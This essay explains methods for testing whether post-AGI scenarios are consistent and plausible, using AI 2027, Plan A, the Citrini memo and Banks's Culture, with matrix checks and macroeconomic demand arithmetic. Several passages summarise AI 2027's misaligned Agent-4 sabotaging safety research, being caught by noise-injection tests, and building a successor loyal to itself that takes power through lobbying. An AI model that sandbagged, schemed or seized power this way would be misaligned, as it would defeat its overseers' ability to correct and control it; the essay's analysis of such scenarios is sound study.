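# Judging whether scenarios of a world after AGI are plausible and consistent

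## What is a post-AGI scenario, and what can be wrong with one?

A post-AGI scenario describes what the world is like after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, or how it becomes that way. AGI is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, a higher threshold, is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasters, investment analysts, policy advocates and novelists have written such scenarios, and a few have reached millions of readers.

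Most of a scenario is set in the future or in an imaginary time, so readers can rarely check it against events. They can still check whether its parts are consistent with one another and with what people already know about economies, machines and governments. How much an inconsistency matters depends on what the author was claiming.

### Four kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the methods of futures research, uses the word "scenario" for both pictures of a future state and accounts of how events unfold. It sorts scenarios by what a user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Early scenario writers such as Kahn and Wiener would not have called anything predictive a scenario, but many practitioners now do.

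Applied to AGI, these questions give three kinds of scenario. A forecast is a claim that events are likely to go roughly as described. An exploration is a claim only that they could go that way. A recommendation is a claim that they should, and that people could make them happen. Fiction is a fourth kind, because a novelist need not make any of these claims.

An objection can be serious for one kind of scenario and irrelevant to another. A one-in-ten chance of coming true is a serious problem for a forecast but hardly matters for an exploration. If a critic says that Congress would never pass a law described in the scenario, that counts against a forecast, but someone recommending the law can reply that Congress ought to pass it. However, a recommendation nearly always contains a forecast of what would happen if people took the advice, and that forecast is open to the usual objections.

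### Four examples

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast that aims for predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. China steals one model in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and whose goals differ from the ones its makers wrote down. Researchers find evidence of this, a whistleblower leaks it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor loyal to itself. By mid-2028 that successor has almost complete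 autonomy. The AI Futures Project wrote the "slowdown" ending as the likeliest way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, but does not recommend it as a roadmap.

The title misled some readers about the forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely (modal) year for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. So even when they published, they did not think AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

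The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, followed in July 2026. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the story, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. As Alexander outlines the plot in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, AI companies keep training stronger models under a shared and rising limit until the mid-2030s, when the two governments pause development once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. They use those AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Even with the slowdown, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's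 dividend" from the proceeds.

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is an exploration written as a memo to investors from June 2028. Citrini is James van Geelen's investment research firm, and his co-author Alap Shah supplied the idea. In the preface, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction." In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The workers cut their spending, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and respond with more AI and more layoffs. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak. The labour share, the fraction of national income that people receive for their work, has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Defaults have spread through private loans to software companies, and the $13 trillion mortgage market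 looks unsafe. They end by returning the reader to February 2026, when the memo was published, and remarking that some of this certainly will not happen.

Some readers treated the memo as a forecast despite its label. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, calls it a thought exercise but repeatedly describes what Citrini "forecasts" and "predicted". According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's dip in share prices may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded with a report disputing the memo's economics, as Fortune (2026) described. An exploration can evidently influence people as a forecast would, which is one reason to test it with some care even when it isn't presented as likely.

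The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published the Culture novels between 1987 and 2012. Banks (1994) begins *A Few Notes on the Culture* by pointing out that the Culture exists only in his mind and the minds of his readers. It is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people, living mostly in space, and was founded by seven or eight humanoid species about nine thousand years before the stories take place. Machines do the manufacturing, and human labour has become hard to tell apart from play. The factory machines are too simple to be conscious, so according to Banks the Culture exploits nobody, human or artificial. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds govern the worlds on which people live. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, treats this as the key to understanding the whole society.

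Banks also meant some of it seriously. In the same essay he argues that a planned economy can be more productive than a market, and that conscious machines might well agree to help the civilisation that made them. Readers can judge these as claims about the real world without spoiling the novels.

The four works also differ in how much time passes between AGI and superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027 and the race ending reaches superintelligence that December, so society has about five months to adjust. In Plan A it has years. In Citrini's 2028, the best AI agents are already much smarter than almost all people at almost everything, but the economy they work in still has mortgages, sales commissions and monthly jobs figures. The Culture passed both thresholds thousands of years ago. A test such as whether factories could be built fast enough may matter greatly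 for one of these worlds and hardly at all for another.

### Four standards

People who call a scenario "unrealistic" may mean that it is internally inconsistent, implausible, improbable or unhelpful for making decisions. Internal consistency is the narrowest of these standards and requires that no part of the scenario contradict another part or the scenario's own assumptions. Plausibility is a judgement that the scenario could happen, given what is known about how the world works. Probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a stated outcome is. Decision usefulness is how much a scenario improves its users' choices, whether or not it comes true.

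A scenario can easily meet one standard and miss another. Suppose a novelist gives starships a fixed speed of a hundred times that of light, and every voyage takes exactly as long as that speed implies. The story is consistent but not plausible, because physics as we know it rules such ships out. Banks seems to accept this about his own books. He calls AI likely in our species' future, and probably inevitable, "unlike FTL [faster-than-light] travel".

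A scenario that contradicts itself has probability zero as written, although a corrected version might be quite likely. A plausible scenario can still be improbable. Plan A's authors, for example, think it plausible enough to aim for, but according to Rodriguez and Cox, they give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these numbers imply roughly a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

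Such odds would be poor for a forecast, but whether they count against a recommendation depends on the alternatives, which Kokotajlo thinks are worse. In Axios' *First look* at the plan, he defends recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen. Alexander reports a more practical aim, which is for Plan A to serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is better than Plan A. This is an appeal to decision usefulness, and it could succeed even if no government adopts the plan.

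Similar reasoning lies behind *AI 2027*, which calls predicting how superhuman AI would go an "impossible task" and compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". That is a weaker ambition than accurate prediction. A vivid story with the wrong dates might still prompt useful preparation, though it might also prompt the wrong preparation if people act on the dates.

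### Five ways to fail

The most obvious flaw in a scenario is a contradiction. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A pointed out that a footnote had world output growing "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. Two hundred orders of magnitude is a one followed by two hundred zeros. The same footnote has average wealth rising about 200-fold, which is presumably the intended figure for output too. A 200-fold rise takes between seven and eight doublings, which fit within a decade under the plan's cap of one doubling a year, so correcting the slip leaves the story intact. A contradiction is serious when it involves a load-bearing assumption, one whose failure would overturn the scenario's main conclusion.

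Missing money or missing buyers are harder to spot, because each sentence can look reasonable alone. A scenario has economic closure if every good produced in it has a buyer or a use, and every income has a source and a recipient. In Citrini's memo, output keeps growing for a time while households spend less and machines buy no consumer goods, which raises the question of who buys or uses the output. Plan A raises the question of where income comes from. In Alexander's outline, the citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase over two years in which an economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold. Alexander explains that the dividend tracks the supply of computing power and that the dollar figures allow for extreme deflation, so there need not be an error here, but a reader has to compare these growth rates before knowing what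 the figures mean.

Scenarios can also go wrong by speeding everything up together. Software can copy itself in minutes, but building power stations and running clinical trials can't be sped up nearly as much, so a scenario that accelerates them all equally will contain impossible dates. *AI 2027* tries to avoid this. In September 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, which by a crude count equals 15 million human researchers. Yet progress in AI methods speeds up only fiftyfold, because the copies must share a limited amount of computing power for their experiments. The fiftyfold estimate is debatable, but it accounts for what holds the faster process back, which careless scenarios fail to do.

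A scenario can also fail because its people act against their own interests when the plot needs them to. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, two of the most common criticisms of Plan A are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. The objection about China is more damaging. Alexander acknowledges that the story simply assumes a wise America, since America is the country receiving the advice, while its rivals still have to behave believably. The plan can therefore still stand as a recommendation even if America would refuse it. But if China would refuse, or would sign and then cheat successfully, the plan does not work even for a wise America. Another reader of the announcement objected that an American government that believed superintelligence was as dangerous as the plan assumes would probably take over the AI companies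 instead of leaving them in private hands.

The last failure is the most specific to this subject. An author calls a mind superhuman but has it miss something an attentive reader would notice, usually because the story would otherwise stop. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is caught when its overseers add random noise to copies of it and find that performance on some safety research improves, as though the AI had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. A reader may fairly ask why so capable a system let this happen. *AI 2027* answers that Agent-4 is not a perfect schemer, and acknowledges that predicting what such a system would do is hard, like predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Later in the race ending, the plot depends less on such predictions. Agent-5, the successor, gains power through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and the scenario notes that this part would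 still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at these things as a typical corporate lobbyist.

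## How can the parts of a scenario be checked against each other?

One careful reader was enough to catch the misprinted growth figure in Plan A, which sits in a single footnote. A claim on page 5 that rules out a claim on page 50 is harder to notice. Scenario researchers look for such conflicts by breaking a world into a short list of factors and comparing them two at a time, while the AI Futures Project looks for them by writing the story out in detail.

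### Striking out impossible pairs

Morphological analysis is the oldest of these methods. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces it to Fritz Zwicky's work at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s and describes uses from engineering design to creative writing. The analyst lists the factors that define the world, such as who owns the AI systems or whether governments have signed a treaty, and gives each factor a short list of possible states. Choosing one state for every factor gives a world. The analyst then makes a consistency matrix, a table with one cell for every pair of states from different factors, and marks the pairs that cannot coexist. Any world containing a marked pair is inconsistent.

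When a scenario has many factors, checking pairs of states takes far fewer checks than examining whole worlds. With N factors of v states each, there are v^N worlds but only ½N(N−1) × v² pairs. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 worlds and 405 pairs. An eleventh factor would triple the number of worlds but add only 90 pairs. Ruling out just one of the original 405 pairs eliminates a ninth of all the worlds, or 6,561.

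*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) distinguishes three reasons for marking a pair of conditions as inconsistent. Some conflicts are logical. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, the option "only largest cities" contradicted a policy of giving everyone the same shelter quality. Others are empirical, such as a plan to reduce earthquake risk by preventing earthquakes. The rest are normative. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it, which is possible but bad policy. Only logical and empirical conflicts should count when testing whether a scenario is consistent, because a foolish or cruel world could still exist and excluding it would hide a danger.

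Ritchey also warns against marking two states as incompatible when they conflict only through some other factor. For example, low labour income conflicts with strong consumer demand only if people have no other income. Marking that pair as incompatible would rule out Plan A's world, where most people live on a dividend.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used morphological analysis to build scenarios of advanced AI for policymakers. Its nine yes-or-no factors give 512 possible worlds. The Centre ruled out worlds with a US-China arms race but no AI that can greatly speed up AI research, because it judged that governments would not make AI a high enough security priority without such AI. A reader could reasonably dispute that judgement. The Centre also dropped worlds where anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought these plausible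 but less relevant to policy, so a world's absence from the final set does not mean it was inconsistent.

Checking claims only in pairs can miss a contradiction, as one of the Centre's eliminations shows. The eliminated scenario combines three claims: one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no multilateral agreement on AI. Any two of these can be true together. With an agreement, for example, an international consortium could be far ahead of everyone while the American and Chinese companies stay close to each other. Without an agreement, the front-runner would presumably be a national developer, and if it is American, its lead over China must be at least a year, which contradicts the second claim.

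The number of worlds left also depends on how strict the analyst is. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) built thousand-year futures for Earth to help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for. They used Anthropic's model Claude to draft arguments for and against each pair, corrected its mistakes, and scored the pair from 0 to 3 for consistency. For politics, economy and society they struck out 8 of 20 pairs, which cut 16 worlds to 3. For technology they struck out 50 of 113 pairs, which cut 360 worlds to 11. They kept pairs scoring 2 ("moderate" consistency) or 3 in the social matrix, but only pairs scoring 3 in the technological one.

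Discarding 349 of 360 technological futures a thousand years ahead seems too strict. Ritchey finds that long-term models tend to keep many of their worlds, because distant developments are hard to exclude with confidence. The cut-off probably explains much of the difference. In the social matrix, the only surviving world without scarcity is one in which everybody shares political power. This is odd, because it isn't obvious why abundance and rule by a few could not coexist. It also means that anyone who regards Banks's Minds as a ruling few would have to call the Culture inconsistent.

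### Adding up the influences

A consistency matrix records whether two states can coexist, but not which one affects the other or how strongly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 to take account of both. As Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains, experts score how far each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a world, the analyst takes each factor in turn and adds up the scores that its possible states receive from the other factors. The world is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, with ties allowed. In symbols, for every factor j and every alternative state l:

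Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the world, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the influence of that state on state l of factor j.

An example with three factors, each with two possible states, shows how this works. Labour income is high or low. Ownership of AI is broad if most households receive a substantial share of its profits, and concentrated if few do. Mass-market demand, meaning what ordinary households spend, is strong or weak. The scores below are illustrative, not estimates. Each score is the influence on the state at the top of its column, and the influence on the opposite state is the same number with the sign reversed.

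| Influence of | on high labour income | on broad ownership | on strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High labour income | – | +1 | +2 |
| Low labour income | – | −2 | −2 |
| Broad ownership | 0 | – | +3 |
| Concentrated ownership | 0 | – | −1 |
| Strong demand | +2 | 0 | – |
| Weak demand | −2 | 0 | – |

The reasoning behind the scores is that people with good wages can save and buy shares, people with wages or profits can spend, and companies with many customers hire more workers. In a world with low labour income, concentrated ownership and strong demand, strong demand receives −2 from low labour income and −1 from concentrated ownership, a total of −3, while weak demand receives +3. Demand should therefore be weak, because most households have neither wages nor profits to spend. A consistency matrix would not have ruled this world out, because no single pair in it is impossible.

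The same sums for all eight worlds give these results:

| Labour income | Ownership | Demand | Factors in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Broad | Strong | None: survives |
| High | Broad | Weak | Labour income, demand |
| High | Concentrated | Strong | Ownership |
| High | Concentrated | Weak | All three |
| Low | Broad | Strong | Labour income, ownership |
| Low | Broad | Weak | Ownership, demand |
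| Low | Concentrated | Strong | Labour income, demand |
| Low | Concentrated | Weak | None: survives |

Two of the possible worlds are consistent. In one, people earn well, own a share of the AI and spend freely. In the other, wages are low, ownership is concentrated and demand is weak. The scenario in Citrini's memo is moving roughly toward the second.

However, the prosperous world depends on the assumption that strong demand raises labour income. That may hold while companies need people, but after AGI they might meet extra demand by buying more machines. If strong demand scores −1 for high labour income instead of +2, the scores favour low labour income whether demand is strong or weak, and only the bleak world survives. If a law also gives every household a share of AI profits, and this adds +3 to broad ownership, the +3 outweighs the −2 from low labour income, and broad ownership keeps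 demand strong. The one surviving world then has low labour income, broad ownership and strong demand, much like Plan A, which on these scores depends on its citizen's dividend.

The change of sign also illustrates a general difficulty: one factor's influence on another can depend on the state of a third. Here, the effect of demand on wages depends on whether machines can do the work. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, handles such cases with a separate matrix for each condition. A scenario that starts before AGI and ends after it may well need at least two matrices.

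The method can identify consistent worlds, but predicting which one an inconsistent world would turn into requires some evidence about how quickly each factor changes. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for repairing an inconsistent world step by step. They all lead to the same set of consistent worlds, but different rules can lead from the same start to different members of that set. For example, under the original scores, correcting only the factor that is furthest out of place turns the world with low labour income, concentrated ownership and strong demand into the bleak world in one step. Correcting every misplaced factor at once, and repeating, turns it into the prosperous world after four steps.

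Most readers could do all this in their heads for three factors, but it gets harder with more. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions, and only 2 of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent. Two of the five, Tom and Ray, agree with each other in both, although neither influences the other directly. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, of which about half typically matter. The psychologist George Miller put the number of interacting items that people can reliably handle at about seven. This is a good reason to do the sums even for a scenario that somebody has already written. A critic can extract the factors from the story, score their influences on one another and check whether the combination is consistent.

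The scores are still judgements, and anyone who is free to choose them can make a favoured world pass the check. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had one language model play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which makes about 14 million possible worlds and requires 1,890 scores. The panel also rated its confidence in each score. Ross and Ross then varied the scores at random, more widely where confidence was low, to see which results depended on doubtful judgements. This is useful when the panel recognises which of its scores are doubtful, but it does not help much if the panel is confidently wrong, and five experts played by one model could easily share a mistake.

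In a later paper, *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) describes the multi-period version of the method as "structured expert judgement" and warns against treating how often a result appears across these runs as its probability. He also reports a criticism that consistency rules can leave very few worlds or none. If every world fails, the most likely explanation is an error in the matrix, since the real future will presumably be consistent with itself.

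Work on AI depends on expert opinion in the same way. In a study described by the research group Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues reduced 15,116,544 possible worlds, based on 14 factors, to four scenarios by surveying experts and grouping their answers. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them, and that experts on AI disagree widely.

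A scenario can be false even if a good matrix shows that it is consistent. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) call a scenario plausible only if there is also enough evidence that it could occur. Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one, if the critic can defend the scores that caused the failure.

### Asking what happens next

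An analyst can use a matrix to establish that a treaty and a technology are compatible without asking who builds the technology or when. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that people with a policy proposal try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" A world is in equilibrium when no actor could do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. This closely resembles the rule in cross-impact balances, with actors' choices in place of factors' states, and Weimer-Jehle's book also draws an analogy with game theory.

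The exercise is meant to expose several weaknesses in proposals. Some are little more than appeals to agreeable values. Advocates of "democratic, multinational development of AGI", for example, may have no idea what it would involve in practice. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but if AGI can also do the jobs for which people retrain, a scenario that relies on retraining soon becomes hard to continue. Advocates of "beat China to AGI" seldom say what America would do with its lead. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines the United States a year ahead with millions of AGIs and asks what they would do before China catches up.

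A sensible proposal can also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be misaligned, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law making AI companies liable for harm would hardly affect that decision. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could matter more in a scenario where, for example, the main danger is criminals misusing AI, but argues that anyone who expects a race and misaligned AI should propose something that works in that situation.

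The best evidence for the method is an inconsistency the group found in its own work. While planning the scenario that followed *AI 2027*, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist yet. So it added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and changed what it thought governments should do first.

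A consistency matrix could have revealed this conflict, but only if someone had thought to include verification technology as a factor. Writing the story brought that factor to mind. However, a story follows only one path, whereas a matrix covers every combination of the factors the analyst included. The two methods therefore seem more useful together, with stories supplying factors that a matrix lacks.

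One reader objected that equilibrium is the wrong standard because political leaders, Donald Trump in particular, often act on ego or whim. In the comments, the AI Futures Project replied that it uses the question only as a sanity check and does not claim the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, that counts against the plan unless its author can explain why the actor would do so. This seems right, and it applies to forecasts too.

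Passing the test does not show that a policy is good, because an inventive author can probably write a story in which almost any policy turns out well. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which lets the client reject unworkable designs without having to hire the firm. For proposals meant to help only at the margin, the group suggests a partial remedy, which is to start from the future one actually expects and ask how much it has to change before the proposal makes a difference.

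The AI Futures Project also admits that writing a scenario can produce "illusory confidence", because authors become surer of their views while still confused about parts they glossed over. Detail also tends to make events feel more likely than they are. The group still thinks that scenario scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, but it supports this with examples rather than a comparison of the two. It recommends outside reviewers and several different scenarios. Another precaution would be to have someone who hasn't read the story fill in the matrix from the list of factors, since they would have no reason to choose scores that make the plot look consistent.

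## If machines do the work, who buys what they make?

In the three-factor matrix, "demand" meant only what ordinary households spend. But companies also buy machines, governments buy roads and weapons, and foreigners buy exports. A scenario in which most people are poor can still have economic closure if these other buyers buy the output that households cannot afford.

### What has to add up

The usual measure of a country's output is its gross domestic product (GDP). An identity from national accounting divides it among the buyers:

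Y = C + I + G + NX

In the identity Y = C + I + G + NX, Y is output, C is consumption by households, I is investment, G is what the government buys, and NX is exports minus imports. Investment means new buildings, equipment and software, plus any additions to stocks of unsold goods. The identity is true by definition, since even an unsold car counts as investment by its maker. It is still a useful test of a scenario, because a carmaker with too many unsold cars will soon build fewer.

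In round numbers, American households buy 68 of every 100 dollars of US output. Investment accounts for 18 and government purchases for 17, while imports exceed exports by 3. Suppose a scenario has output rising to 102 while consumption falls to 60. The other three items must then total 42 instead of 32, and a reader can ask what the extra 10 dollars are spent on. Exports cannot account for the difference in the world as a whole, because one country's exports are another's imports.

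Some kinds of spending are easy to misclassify. An owner who buys shares from another shareholder has not invested in this sense, because the purchase creates no new machine. A law firm's AI subscription is a cost of producing legal services, so it does not count separately, but the data centre behind it counts as investment when the AI company builds it. Government payments to households count only when the households spend them. According to Columbia Business School, GDP includes investment as soon as a company spends the money, whether or not the investment ever earns a return. An investment boom could therefore keep output up for a few years even if the money turns out to have been wasted.

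### Ghost GDP

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises the "Ghost GDP" in Citrini's memo as output that benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates among human consumers. In the memo (Citrini, 2026), white-collar workers hold half of all US jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so office layoffs hurt nearly every company that sells to consumers.

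Most recessions correct themselves. When builders have built too much, for example, they stop building, interest rates fall, and building resumes. In Citrini's scenario, layoffs and falling sales keep making each other worse, because AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers might have moved to. The memo therefore has unemployment reaching 10.2% and share prices falling 38%.

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities (2026) replied that productivity cannot surge while demand collapses and measured output rises, because the national accounts would not balance. That is correct, but it weakens the memo less than it might seem to, because output can rise while household spending falls if some other item rises by more. In the memo, companies spend part of what they save on wages on AI, and GE Vernova, which makes turbines for power stations, has sold all its capacity until 2040, so ghost GDP could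 be investment. The accounts rule out only a world in which output rises even though investment, government purchases and exports fail to make up for lost consumption. A boom followed by a slump would not contradict them.

Flight also argues that profits would not disappear along with wages, because their owners can reinvest, distribute or spend them and governments can tax them. In his view, a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of human labour, no response from governments, almost no investment opportunities, and computing power that can expand without limit. He expects computing power to hit limits early. Replacing office workers would take far more of it than companies use now, and if that demand made computing more expensive than human labour for some tasks, companies would keep people doing them.

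In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics blogger Noah Smith separates the memo's claim about which industries AI will disrupt from its claim that this will crash the economy. He leaves the first claim to people who know those industries. He objects to the second because Citrini uses no explicit macroeconomic model, so readers cannot see which assumptions produce the crash. He can think of two "vaguely plausible" ways for an AI boom to cause one, but considers neither very likely. He also doesn't accept the fall in software and finance shares after the memo's publication as evidence for it. He suspects a wave of sentiment caused the fall, since analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had presumably thought about AI before the memo mentioned those companies.

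Citrini's claim that growth can bypass workers for a long time does have some historical support. Lichtenberg reports a parallel that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested to a Financial Times columnist. During the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named the pause, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another since the early 1970s. But British output kept growing during the original pause, so people were still buying it, and the parallel does little to explain a crash.

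The debts in the memo may better explain a fall in output. A manager who loses her job cannot pay her mortgage out of an AI company's profits. Even if total income stays the same at first, moving it from borrowers to owners can cause defaults, and banks that lose money on defaults lend less. Output can then fall, though it still equals total income.

A growth model cannot rebut the memo if it rules out slumps from the start. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for example, sets output equal to what the economy can produce, which excludes any recession caused by displaced workers spending less. The paper acknowledges that such a recession may be the outcome people fear most.

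### How far could output fall?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas works out what such a slump would require. He begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants at most ten of each per day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The owners want only 200 items a day in total, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand mostly idle.

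His model replaces the island with two groups of households. Out of each extra dollar of income, workers spend 0.90 and owners spend 0.20. Workers receive 0.60 of all income, so for the economy as a whole the share of an extra dollar that people spend is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

Households also make baseline purchases of 38, whatever their income. The simplest version has no investment, government or foreign trade, so output equals consumption:

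Y = 38 + 0.62Y, which gives Y = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

AGI then reduces the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption, but only to 40, because Imas assumes that people already have nearly all they want. The same two steps now give

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235

Y = 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output falls by almost half, even though the economy can produce much more than before. To keep output at 100, baseline consumption would have to rise to 76.5, about twice its original level.

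The formula also gives the labour share below which output starts to fall, for any level of baseline consumption:

| Baseline consumption after AGI | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 57 (half as much again) | 33% |
| 76 (double) | 6% |
| 80 or more | Output does not fall |

Imas writes that, depending on how consumption responds to lower prices, the labour share would have to fall a lot before output shrank. On his own numbers, this is true only if consumption responds strongly. With a baseline of 40, a fall in the labour share of just over three percentage points is enough to shrink output.

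In the memo, labour's share falls only from 56% to 46%. If workers and owners spend as Imas assumes and nothing else changes, this cuts output by about 15%. So a severe slump does not require near-total replacement of human labour, as Flight supposed, provided that no other spending makes up for the lost consumption.

That proviso matters a lot, because in the simple model whatever the owners don't spend disappears. In a real economy, they would put it in banks, bonds or shares, interest rates would tend to fall, and companies would find it cheaper to borrow and build. In the example based on the memo, extra investment worth 7% of output would prevent the slump entirely. Citadel Securities put spending on AI infrastructure and equipment at about 2% of US GDP in early 2026, or $650 billion, so raising it to about 9% would be enough. That would be a huge increase in two years, but the figure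 is specific enough to debate.

Imas's second version of the model includes investment. Before AGI, the economy has capital worth three years of output and invests 15% of output each year. After the labour share falls to 0.05, keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of it. Imas considers this unrealistic unless profitable opportunities become much more common. Otherwise output drops to about 37, lower than in the simple version, because companies with fewer customers also buy fewer machines.

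Falling interest rates would normally prevent this by making more projects worthwhile. In Imas's model, they fail to prevent it if rates reach a floor, such as zero, while people still want to save more than companies want to invest. The memo's scenario does not clearly reach that point. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in the winter of 2026–27, which leaves room for a further fall.

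Imas himself thinks AI will probably not make the economy shrink. He expects a gradual transition in which people keep some work that depends on physical presence, trust or legal responsibility. He also expects rich owners to spend money on new products and companies to invest in them. He doubts that governments would do nothing while output fell, since a national investment fund could pay everyone a dividend. He concludes that weak demand could slow growth, but that a shrinking economy would require too many extreme assumptions at once.

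The assumption that people run out of wants is probably the weakest. Imas illustrates it with artificial light, whose price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much. But a reader commented that use per person rose about 13,000-fold, according to figures he looked up. If that is anywhere near right, people in 1800 were far from satisfied with the light they had.

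Too little saving can also shrink an economy. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the economy's machines. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer programmers. Wages eventually fall, workers save less, and the stock of machines runs down. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below where it started, with 65% less capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. An author therefore can't always make a scenario add up by having people spend more.

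### Machines that buy machines

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the worry about too little demand is mistaken. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, he argues that such powerful AI would create new products people wanted too much to hoard their money. Falling prices would also let them buy more with the money they already had. If spending were still weak, the central bank could create more money, and whoever received it could invest in AI. People keep hoarding money at very low interest rates only when there is little worth buying or investing in, which would hardly be the case during an AI boom.

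This is a good answer to the island story, in which nobody invents anything after the coconut harvester, but it is less convincing for households in debt. When wages and prices fall, a mortgage payment stays the same, so people with savings gain and people with large mortgages lose. Cowen's argument that people would keep spending after losing their jobs works best for those with savings.

Cowen also asks where AI companies' revenue could come from if most people could not afford their products, and infers that prices must fall until they can. But AI companies could sell to other companies. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann modeled the extreme case, an economy in which the only purpose of goods is to produce more goods, and which grows as fast as its production methods allow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines this von Neumann growth rate as how fast an economy can grow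 if it reinvests all its output, and estimates it from data on 398 US industries.

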